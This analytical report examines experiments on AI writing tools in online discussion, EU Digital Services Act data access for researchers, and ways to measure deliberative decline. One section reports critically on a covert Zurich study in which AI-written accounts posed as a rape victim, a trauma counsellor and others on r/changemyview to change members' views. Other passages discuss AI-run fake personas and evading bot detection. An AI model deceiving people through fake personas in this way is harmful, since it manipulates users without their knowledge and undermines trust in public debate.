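For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) recruited 680 Americans and put them into 136 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group to one of four AI tools or to a control condition without AI. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The platform resembled Reddit, and GPT-4o powered all four tools:

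- Chat was an assistant in a sidebar that answered questions and helped with wording.
- Conversation Starter offered ideas for beginning a reply.
- Feedback gave advice on a draft before the member posted it.
- Suggestions offered three finished replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

Comments were longer with every tool, averaging 28.6 words in the Chat groups and 18.8 in the control groups. Members also clicked "dislike" more often with every tool, but their other judgments varied by tool.

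| Tool | Members who used it | Significantly lower ratings of other members' comments | Change in ratings of replies received (scale of 1 to 5) | Other members suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94% | Yes | −0.18 (p = 0.08) | 38.9% |
| Conversation Starter | 72% | Yes | −0.29 (p = 0.004) | 37.7% |
| Feedback | 75% | No | −0.09 (p = 0.39) | 39.1% |
| Suggestions | 64% | No | +0.07 (p = 0.53) | 43.6% |

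According to the paper's main text, members of all other groups except the Suggestions groups rated the replies they received significantly lower than members of the control groups did. The changes in the table come from a regression that also accounts for age, party and other traits, and only the Conversation Starter result is clear in that regression.

Even that result is less certain than it looks. Members of a group rate the same conversation, so their ratings are not independent, and Møller and colleagues report no adjustment for this. If ratings within a group of five correlate at 0.3, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as the regression assumes, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.05.

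The tools did have benefits. Participation was more even in the Conversation Starter groups, and people who had used Chat became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions.

Members of the AI groups knew they had a tool and could guess that others had it too, so suspicion might have lowered their ratings whatever the comments were like. Suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Suggestions groups were the most suspicious and their ratings did not fall. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a nutrition text made little difference to readers' ratings. But only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it mentioned a source, so most had probably overlooked the label.

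When members used a ready-made reply, they chose the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time. On basic income, the figures were 51% and 20%. If people choose the same way on real forums, this kind of tool will produce a lot of polite agreement and few answers to opposing arguments.

### Whether AI text made other people write worse

Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI lowered the quality of later conversation in a thread, even among members who weren't using it. The experiment was not designed to detect this kind of harmful spillover, because everyone in an AI group had the tool and no members were randomly chosen to go without it. In the Chat groups, only seven of 125 people never used it. The paper also doesn't compare what non-users wrote before and after AI text entered a thread.

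The nearest evidence of spillover is the lower ratings of replies, but people with the tool wrote those replies. Between 16% and 19% of comments in the Conversation Starter groups shared wording with the AI's suggestions. If these comments alone caused the fall of 0.29, readers must have rated them about 1.7 points lower than the rest, a very large gap on a five-point scale. Something else probably contributed. It could have been spillover, but members could also have put the tool's ideas in their own words.

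Researchers could run a better test by giving the AI tool to two randomly chosen members of each five-person group. They could then compare the other three members with members of groups that had no AI.

### Rewording messages about gun control

An earlier experiment came close to that design. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In the treated pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, which on every other turn offered three new versions of the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted a suggestion about two-thirds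 of the time.

The benefits were clearest for the partner who had no assistant. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in the control pairs did, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, defined here as willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out. Because the assistant was randomly assigned, this is much better evidence of spillover than the ratings in the groups of five, and the spillover was positive. But these results reflect how partners felt and don't show that they argued better.

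The assistant changed the tone of messages but not their topics, and it did not affect anyone's views on gun laws. Its suggestions would probably raise DQI scores for respect but leave those for level of justification about the same. The conversation-quality ratings are closer to the last condition in Scudder's listening index, which is whether the speaker feels heard. GPT-3 wrote some of the words that made partners feel heard, which makes these ratings harder to interpret. But the people who sent those words also became more willing to respect their opponents, so the courtesy may have been sincere.

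When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the effects had lasted.

Some later experiments have people talk to an AI instead of to each other. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compares an AI partner that tries to win the argument with one that looks for common ground, and both with writing tasks that involve no AI. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tests chatbots that defy partisan stereotypes, for example by agreeing with someone from the other party, and also measures the quality of the discussion. Such studies can show how a chatbot affects individual attitudes, but studying public deliberation also requires finding out what the participants then say to each other.

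### A chatbot that asks questions before the debate

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, measured exactly that. They randomly assigned Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks:

- a conversation with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might argue, without taking a side
- writing answers to similar questions alone
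- watching an unrelated video.

People who had done the same task then met in groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion without AI. They discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or federal funding for public broadcasters. The final sample was 1,173 people in 391 groups. About a fifth of the people recruited did not end up in a completed group, but the share was similar in all three conditions.

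The main outcome was an adapted DQI. The team replaced the participation category with one that measures whether speakers respond to others. A language model then scored each relevant message on all seven categories, and the team averaged the totals for each group.

| Comparison | Difference in DQI total per message | 95% interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot v. video | +0.23 | 0.06 to 0.39 | 0.31 |
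| Chatbot v. writing alone | +0.19 | 0.02 to 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Writing alone v. video | +0.03 | −0.13 to 0.19 | 0.05 |

The average group sent about 20 relevant messages, so a gain of 0.23 per message adds up to roughly five extra points over a discussion. Respect for counterarguments (+0.08), level of justification (+0.06) and constructive politics (+0.05) account for most of the gain, although none of these increases over the video groups was statistically significant on its own.

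Li and colleagues attribute the effect to groups whose members held opposing views. The estimated gain was 0.27 in those groups and 0.03 in groups where no two members started on opposite sides. But the second estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.32. The difference is 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance.

A bigger concern is that the same model, Google's Gemma, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions. If participants picked up its phrasing, an LLM judge's preference for LLM-like text could have produced some of the gain. The team compared Gemma's scores with human ratings of 108 messages, but only 89 of these were relevant, or about 30 per condition. The human and Gemma totals were within one point of each other for just 48% of those. If they typically differ by 1.5 points, the comparison has a margin of error of

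1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.76 points

for any bias towards one condition, more than three times the reported effect. Google's Gemini gave the groups similar scores (a correlation of 0.88), but two models from one company may share a bias.

Some evidence for the benefit does not depend on Gemma's scores. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons 0.16 standard deviations higher than people who had watched the video did. After the discussion, that difference was no longer significant. The chatbot may have taught people some of what they would have learned from each other anyway.

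### Why the results differ

These three experiments tested different uses of AI and asked different judges.

| | Groups of five | Pairs discussing guns | Reflection before debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people used AI | While writing | While writing | Before the discussion |
| What it provided | Ideas, replies or advice | New wording | Questions |
| Who judged quality | Other members | The two partners | A language model |
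| Result | No better, and worse with two tools | Better for the partner | Better |

The difference in tools or the difference in judges could explain the disagreement. People can post a chatbot's idea without thinking about it, but after answering a chatbot's questions they still have to write every message themselves. A reader and a coder can also reach opposite verdicts on the same text.

Suppose the parent posts this comment in the town's forum: "Close the street from eight to nine, because drivers have hit two children there at drop-off time this year." It has 19 words, about the average for the control groups, and scores 2 for level of justification. A chatbot then suggests adding "It would also improve air quality, which benefits children's health." With that sentence, the comment has 29 words, about the average for the Chat groups, and scores 3 because it contains a second complete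 justification.

Her neighbours may like it less. They learned something about their street from the first sentence, but the second could appear in a comment about any street. If the baker and three others add similar sentences, everyone has more to read and learns little. In their written feedback, many participants in the groups of five called the AI's text generic or impersonal.

A few such sentences would be enough to affect a study. Between 13% and 16% of comments in the Chat groups shared wording with the assistant. If one comment in seven gained a second justification in this way, the average would rise by 0.14, more than twice the gain in justification that Li and colleagues found.

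Adjusting statistically for comment length could remove a real benefit along with the padding, because the tool made the comments longer and some of the extra words may contain good reasons. It would be better to collect both coders' ratings and participants' own judgments of the same discussions. Human coders who don't know which groups had AI could apply the DQI to the comments from the groups of five. Li and colleagues already asked participants whether they had felt heard and learned something new, but the paper doesn't compare those answers between conditions.

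### What half an hour cannot show

In all three experiments, paid volunteers talked to strangers, and nothing depended on the outcome. The conversations lasted half an hour or less, so the volunteers had little time to adapt. Over several months, writers might tire of a tool or learn to use it well. Readers might learn to skip generic comments, or give up on the forum. The effects of rewording had disappeared after three months without the assistant, but nobody knows what three months of continuous use would have done.

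Small groups also can't show the effects of mass use. Five people can read everything the others write, even if each comment is 50% longer. In a thread of 1,000 comments, an increase from 18.8 to 28.6 words per comment raises the reading time at 240 words a minute from 78 minutes to about two hours. Readers would probably see a smaller share of the debate, and the forum's ranking algorithm would have more influence over which comments they see.

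Sudden changes in access to AI can provide evidence on a larger scale. Miller (2026), in *How generative AI is changing the volume and tone of consumer reviews*, reports that hotel reviews became fewer, shorter and less opinionated when Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. That fits the finding that AI tools lengthen comments, though hotel reviews are not part of a debate. Researchers could study Italian political forums over the same four weeks, but they might not find a measurable effect because little AI text was in use then.

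Hostile use of AI is the hardest to test. The volunteers in these experiments had no reason to deceive each other, while people who run fake personas do. A realistic experiment on fake personas would have to place them among people who don't know that any are present.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

In a small experiment, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written contributions in the Reddit forum r/changemyview over almost four months, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. They wanted to know how well an LLM could change people's minds, and didn't tell the members or moderators until they had finished. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

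Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

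The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and fully comply with Reddit's rules. The researchers did neither. The moderators said the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that the researchers, not the university, were therefore responsible for it.

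The study also produced very little usable evidence. Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they decided not to publish. Even a published result would have been about persuasion, not whether members gave better reasons or answered each other more often.

The experiment may have damaged the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members could still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they couldn't. The experiment also complicates later research, because anyone comparing r/changemyview before and after ChatGPT now has to remove the experiment's comments. Researchers can do this because the moderators published a list of the accounts, but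 allowing for members who became more suspicious, or left, after April 2025 is much harder.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias call the experiment unethical but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first. With their agreement, a team could offer an optional AI tool in randomly chosen threads and compare how people without the tool write in those threads and in the others. This would test for spillover over months, instead of minutes, among people who chose to join the discussion.

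An announced experiment would work less well for fake personas, because members who knew that some accounts were fake would start to doubt real ones too. In the groups of five, control-group members suspected 13.8% of the others of using AI, even though they had no AI tool in the experiment and were forbidden to use outside ones. If an announcement made people less willing to answer strangers in every thread, comparing threads with and without personas would understate the harm. To study hostile use, researchers will mostly have to examine operations that someone else has already run, and they need data from the platforms to do so.

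## Access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

Platform companies hold much of the evidence that studies of AI and debate have so far lacked. Their records can show which posts moderators deleted, which comments each user saw and which accounts used scripts to post. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers who study certain risks to society.

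### The records a study needs

Suppose the argument about the school street takes place on one of these platforms. The baker sets out her objection but ends with an insult, so a moderator deletes the comment. The parent's careful answer, written before the deletion, stays up. A researcher who downloads the thread a year later finds the answer but not the objection, and can't tell how well the answer addressed it.

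A full study would need at least these records:

| Data | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Whole threads, with each reply linked to the post it answers | To judge whether people answer each other's arguments |
| Deleted posts, with the date and reason | To tell better behaviour from stricter moderation |
| Who saw each comment | To measure the debate that people read, not just the one they wrote |
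| Signs of automation, such as posting times and shared internet addresses | To find fake personas without relying on their wording |
| AI labels and logs of the platform's own writing tools | To estimate the AI share without a detector |
| Dates of changes to ranking and moderation | To separate the effect of AI from the effect of the platform |

The records of AI use would be incomplete, because a platform can log when someone uses its own writing tools but not when they draft a comment in ChatGPT. It might log that a user pasted in 200 words at once, but the text could have come from a word processor.

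Researchers used to get some of this data easily. Pushshift, an independent archive, copied Reddit comments soon after people posted them, so it often kept comments that moderators later deleted. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023 and later restored it only for moderators' use. Twitter, now X, ended free access for researchers the same year. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X's "Pro" tier costs at least $5,000 a month. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok still has a research interface, but *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes it as incomplete and buggy.

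### When the company also sets the conditions

Companies have sometimes shared much more by agreement. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. In one, Guess and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) took a random group of consenting users off the usual ranked feed and showed them the newest posts first for three months, starting in late September 2020. On Facebook, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

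A later dispute concerned the users who had kept the ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around election day to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that misinformation's share of the news people saw fell by about a quarter. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for those three months, but for part of that time the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual. The experiment therefore can't show whether Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

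Facebook had acknowledged some of the emergency measures at the time, but readers of the study needed to know what had changed and when. The same problem could distort a study of AI text. If researchers measured the effect of AI-written replies while a platform was pushing them down the page, the replies would look harmless.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff had handled the raw data, and Wagner did not think later projects should copy the arrangement. Article 40 is meant to replace such permission with a legal duty to provide access.

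### Public data

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 after the latest additions in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Each service has to assess the "systemic risks" it creates, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A study of whether people still answer each other's arguments should qualify as research on these risks. But Article 40's data access rules don't cover parliaments, government consultations or small local forums.

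Article 40(12) covers data already visible on the platform, such as posts and replies. Researchers apply to the company for access. According to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, they don't have to belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what their project needs.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to data. Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the decision, which Marsh and Seiling describe. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. It later mentioned only three employees who assessed them, all part-time. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications.

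In its decision, the Commission also held that platforms can't make researchers pay for this access or reject them because they work outside the EU. Platforms' terms of service can't forbid eligible researchers from automatically copying (scraping) public pages. The Commission rejected X's argument that research should concern the platform's own design and be directly and exclusively about risks in the EU. A study of how people use AI on a platform can therefore qualify, and it can include American forums if the comparison helps to explain a risk in Europe.

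These rulings could still change. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, but X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither company was giving researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports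 that the TikTok investigation was still open that December. In November 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on another part of the case, how users report illegal content and challenge moderation.

Partial data can be worse for a study than a refusal. Suppose 20% of a forum's comments are rude, and the platform's research interface returns every polite comment but only half of the rude ones. Out of every 100 comments, the researcher receives 80 polite and 10 rude, so the rude share appears to be 11%. If the interface began omitting comments only after ChatGPT's release, the forum would seem to have become much more civil. A high approval rate for data access applications is therefore not enough if the data is incomplete. Snurblog, a blog by the media researcher Axel Bruns, reports that TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X rejected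 about three quarters.

### Vetted access to non-public data

Deleted posts, viewing records and signs of automation are not public, so researchers have to request them under Article 40(4). The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in late October 2025. Every EU country has a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that handles applications. The process has up to six steps:

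1. A researcher at a research organisation applies through an online portal, either to the regulator where the platform has its EU base or to the one in the researcher's own country.
2. If the researcher applies at home, that regulator gives an opinion, but the regulator in the platform's country decides. In 2025, this was Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*.
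3. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to refuse or to send the platform a "reasoned request", which legally requires it to share the data. The regulator can take longer if it explains why.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
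5. A platform that disagrees can propose mediation, which the regulator may decline. Arranging it can take 25 working days and the mediation itself another 40.
6. The platform provides the data, either by sending it or by letting researchers analyse it in a secure computer system.

If every stage ran to its normal limit, the process would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. A court case could add more time. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that a platform might challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law.

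The regulation's examples of available data cover most of what a study of deliberation needs. They include the content that individual users saw, their comments, archives of moderated posts, and changelogs for moderation systems. They also include the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a new feature on some of its users. If a platform tested an AI writing tool on a random half of its users, it has already run a much larger version of the experiment with groups of five. The examples don't mention AI labels or signs of automation, but researchers can ask for data that isn't on the list.

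Platforms also have to publish catalogues of their data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called these catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 talk. Researchers therefore have to guess what records exist. There may also be disputes over what counts as data, because the law doesn't define the term. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms narrow it to aggregated, anonymised datasets. A monthly average of toxicity would fit that description, but researchers couldn't use it to judge whether one person had answered another.

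The rules help researchers who want to score text with a language model. Platforms can't restrict standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows it. If the regulator requires a secure system, the regulator must obtain documents showing that the system has enough computing power for the project. Researchers probably couldn't send text from that system to a company's chatbot, but they could run an open-weight model inside it.

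### Few applications and no approvals

In a 2025 survey by Coimisiún na Meán, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year (Mason Hayes & Curran). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). That is about 15% of the expected rate. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller reported that regulators had still not approved any applications.

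Goanta and Iamnitchi's experience suggests why. They and a colleague wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. They had failed five of the seven conditions. For example, they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They worked full-time at universities, but failed to prove that they qualified as vetted researchers because their documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages.

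Two of the team's members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on Article 40, but the team still prepared its application to the standards of a research grant. It now advises treating the application as a legal filing by the university, with lawyers and data protection staff involved from the start. The team applied before much of the official guidance came out, so later applicants may do better.

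### Conversations with chatbots

People's private exchanges with chatbots leave no public text, and until 2026 Article 40 gave researchers no clear way to access them. On 31 August that year, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit as a platform, according to its announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Both have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

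A chatbot that is not part of a designated service would be outside Article 40 unless it were designated itself. The Commission has said that large AI models could fall under the DSA as part of a service it had already designated. A Commission source later quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine, because it can direct users to websites, and distinguished it from Grok, which is built into X.

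Nobody has yet tested whether Article 40 lets vetted researchers see ChatGPT conversations. The article has no explicit exception for private messages, and the phrase "individual-level content exposure" could cover the answers a chatbot gave someone. But a regulator would have to find the request necessary and proportionate, and EU privacy law gives political opinions extra protection.

Researchers would probably have a better chance of getting counts, such as the number of EU users who have ChatGPT draft a comment for a public consultation each week. These counts would show whether the practice was growing, but not whether users had thought about the arguments.

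A more ambitious project could match text between services. Researchers working inside secure systems could convert every ten-word sequence in ChatGPT's answers and Reddit comments into a code that is hard to reverse. Matching codes would identify comments that people had probably pasted from ChatGPT, without anyone reading the conversations. Researchers could then run a detector on even a small set of these comments to see how much AI text it misses. The method would not catch heavily edited comments or those from other chatbots, and researchers would need a separate approval for each company.

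### Privacy and security

Platforms argue that their data is too sensitive to share because researchers might mishandle it. This happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when data that an academic's app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users went to a political consultancy. According to Bruns, Weller replies that platforms regularly sell the same data. That is a good answer for public posts, but a weaker one for a record of everything someone read, which can reveal much more than what they chose to post.

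Secure systems reduce the risk of leaks. Under the regulation, each researcher needs a personal login, the system must record who used it, and its operator must minimise unauthorised copying. But these measures do not address consent. If the baker had deleted her own comment because she regretted it, she would probably not expect a political scientist to score it. Researchers could limit the intrusion by having a model score deleted comments inside the system and exporting only totals.

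Revealing how platforms catch bots is also risky, because anyone who runs fake personas could use the information to avoid detection. Researchers could instead ask which accounts the platform removed for automation, and when. They would then have to trust the platform's judgment, so it would help if they could check a sample of accounts under stricter conditions.

Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that secrecy also hinders peer review, because reviewers can't fully check results if the research team isn't allowed to share the data. But a summary of each reasoned request must appear on the public portal, so a second team could apply for the same data and repeat the analysis.

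### A request that could test for harm

Suppose a platform announces that it has removed 400 AI-run accounts that posed as local residents in political discussions in one EU country. Researchers want to know whether the accounts made real users less likely to respond to arguments they disagreed with.

Comparing the threads where these accounts posted with ordinary threads would be misleading, because the operators probably chose heated ones. But suppose the platform had caught some of the fake comments within minutes, before any user saw them. The operators chose those threads too, so they make a better comparison group. The researchers could ask for:

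- the text of every comment in the threads where the fake accounts posted, including deleted comments, and the links between replies
- the time the platform removed each fake comment, and which users had seen it, with code numbers in place of names
- the date and reason for all other deletions
- a dated list of changes to ranking and moderation during the period.

They would then measure what share of real users' replies disagree with a post and address its reasons. The results might look like this:

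| Threads | Before the first fake comment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Users saw the fake comments | 20% | 16% |
| The platform removed them unseen | 21% | 20% |

The estimated effect is (16 − 20) − (20 − 21) = −3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 5,400 replies in each of the four cells if replies were independent. If each thread had ten replies per cell and their scores correlated at 0.1, they would need 1.9 times as many, or about 41,000 in total. If an LLM coder made errors at the same rates as in the earlier counterargument example, the total would rise to about 124,000. The researchers could use a calculation like this to explain why the project needs that much data and no more, which would help them meet one of the conditions that Goanta and Iamnitchi failed.

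The code numbers would let the researchers check whether people had stopped answering opponents or whether those who used to answer them had left. The researchers would also need to check that the two groups of threads were developing in the same way before the fake comments appeared, since the platform may catch fakes faster in well-moderated forums. Any fake accounts the platform missed would count as real users, which could bias the result in either direction.

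The study would also depend on how long the platform keeps deleted comments. If the platform had already erased them, it could ask the regulator to change the request because it no longer had the data, which is one of the two grounds for doing so.

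## What would count as catastrophic erosion

Suppose a study of platform data found that fake accounts had cut the share of replies that answer an opponent from 20% to 16%. Researchers could call that a decline, but they could not say whether 16% is still good enough. The DQI can rank two debates, but it has no agreed line between good and bad debate. The political theorist John Dryzek pointed this out in 2007, calling the index "just a comparative measure".

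Drawing such a line would require deciding, for example, how many speakers must give complete reasons before a whole debate counts as reasoned. Bächtiger and Lindell, quoting Dryzek, avoid this with a method from research on democracy. They pick a debate that experts consider excellent and measure others against it.

### Measuring against the best known debate

Bächtiger and Lindell chose a Swiss parliamentary committee that discussed a new constitutional article on languages in the 1990s. Its members met behind closed doors, in a political system built on consensus, and wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Independent coders judged four of its sessions to be close to the deliberative ideal. The researchers compared the committee with ordinary parliamentary debates and with EuroPolis, the discussion among European citizens.

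| Debate | Speeches | Sophisticated or in-depth justification | Appeals to the common good | Explicit respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four best Swiss sessions | 100 | 68% | 31% | 39% |
| Whole Swiss committee debate | 158 | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| Swiss, German, British and US parliaments | 4,805 | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| EuroPolis | 943 | 10% | 16% | 16% |

The benchmark measures how far a debate falls short of the best, but it doesn't set a threshold for catastrophic erosion. Decades before chatbots, ordinary parliaments scored 29 points below the best Swiss sessions on justification. EuroPolis scored 58 points below those sessions, yet only 4% of its contributions were disrespectful, compared with 24% in parliaments. If different forums serve different purposes, as Bächtiger and Lindell suggest, each kind of forum needs its own benchmark.

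The figures are also less reliable than they look. With only 100 speeches, the 68% has a margin of error of about nine points. The coders picked those four sessions for their quality, so the same committee's next session would probably have scored lower. The published respect percentages for parliaments add up to 107%, so at least one of them must be wrong. And because AI agents can score about as well as citizens, a forum could reach its benchmark with very few human participants.

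### Scoring a whole country

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to rate how political decisions are made there, rather than scoring transcripts. Five of those ratings make up its deliberative component. Our World in Data's *Deliberative political institutions index (central estimate)* (2026) describes what the experts judge, and V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) gives the figures on which the last column is based.

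| Rating | What experts judge | Variation it shares with the other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned justification | Whether political leaders give public reasons for their positions | 66% |
| Common good | Whether they appeal to the public good | 40% |
| Counterarguments | Whether they acknowledge and respect opposing arguments | 67% |
| Range of consultation | How widely they consult other elites | 75% |
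| Engaged society | How far the public discusses policy changes | 76% |

The first three closely resemble DQI categories. According to the QoG Institute's *Deliberative component index*, V-Dem combines the five with Bayesian factor analysis, which assumes that one hidden quality makes the ratings rise and fall together and estimates that quality for each country and year. Ratings that move closely with the others get more weight, so appeals to the common good, which move least closely with them, get the least. The index runs from 0 to 1.

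*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that deliberation got substantially worse in 26 countries between 2015 and 2025 and better in 11. Between 1990 and 2000, it got worse in nine and better in 41. A change counts as substantial if it is at least 0.05 and the uncertainty ranges for the two years do not overlap. In 2025, Norway scored 0.99, the UK 0.86, the United States 0.61, Hungary 0.30, Türkiye 0.13 and Venezuela 0.02.

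The last three scores are examples of a collapse on this measure. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of such collapses using V-Dem's broader index of liberal democracy. They calculate that a fall as large as the one in the United States since 2023 took over four years in Hungary, eight in Serbia, and about a decade in India and Türkiye. They attribute the American fall mainly to a president concentrating power and a Congress that allowed it.

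This is why the component can't isolate the effect of AI. If people take up chatbots in the same years that a government silences its critics, the score will fall whatever the chatbots do. The score is just as likely to miss damage that AI does cause. Chatbots could ruin a country's online forums while ministers went on giving reasons, and the score would hardly move, because four of the five ratings concern political elites. *Four Parameters for Measuring Democratic Deliberation* (Fleuß, Helbig and Schaal, 2018) criticises this focus on elites and also objects that a weighted sum ignores the links between forums. A council and a town's online forum might both debate the school street well, but the public's arguments won't affect the decision if no councillor reads the forum.

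Comparisons between countries can produce odd results too. Libya, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, scores 0.84, well above the United States. The measure is also imprecise for comparing a country with its own past. The American score has a standard deviation of 0.126. If the uncertainty range extends one standard deviation either side, the score would have to fall by about 0.25 before the ranges stopped overlapping, so a fall of 0.1 caused by AI would not count as substantial.

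In a commentary published with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand behind the data but consider some of the report's conclusions overstated. They also call the boundaries between its regime types arbitrary. Any score chosen as the point where deliberation has collapsed would be arbitrary in the same way.

### Four possible definitions

A definition of collapse is useful only if researchers can say in advance what they would observe if collapse had happened and what would show that it had not.

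| Definition | Observable test | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Level below a historical floor | The score stays below its lowest value from before 2022 for two years, on the same instrument | The score recovers, or the new low disappears when researchers hold topics and speakers constant |
| Speed of fall | The score falls further in two years than in any two years before 2022 | Places with little AI text show the same fall |
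| Failure of a function | Before a decision, officials or citizens can't tell who is speaking or can't find usable reasons | They can do both in a trial where researchers know the answers |
| Irreversibility | Quality stays low for five years after the AI share has dropped back | Quality recovers within that time |

A historical floor depends on when the record starts. V-Dem's deliberative scores go back to 1900, so Germany's record includes the Nazi dictatorship. Germany now scores 0.98, and its debate could get much worse without reaching that floor. In a forum whose archive starts in 2018, however, one bad year could set a new low. A series that was already falling, such as the one for evidence-based language in Congress, will set new lows even if AI has no effect.

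The speed of a decline is a better warning sign. Nord and colleagues report that only 35 one-year falls in liberal democracy since 1789, or 0.14% of all yearly changes, were larger than the American one in 2025. A fall that rare deserves investigation whatever its cause. But looking only for fast declines would miss a slow one. If a forum's average for level of justification fell by 0.03 a year, it would drop from 1.8 to 1.2 in twenty years without an unusually large fall in any single year.

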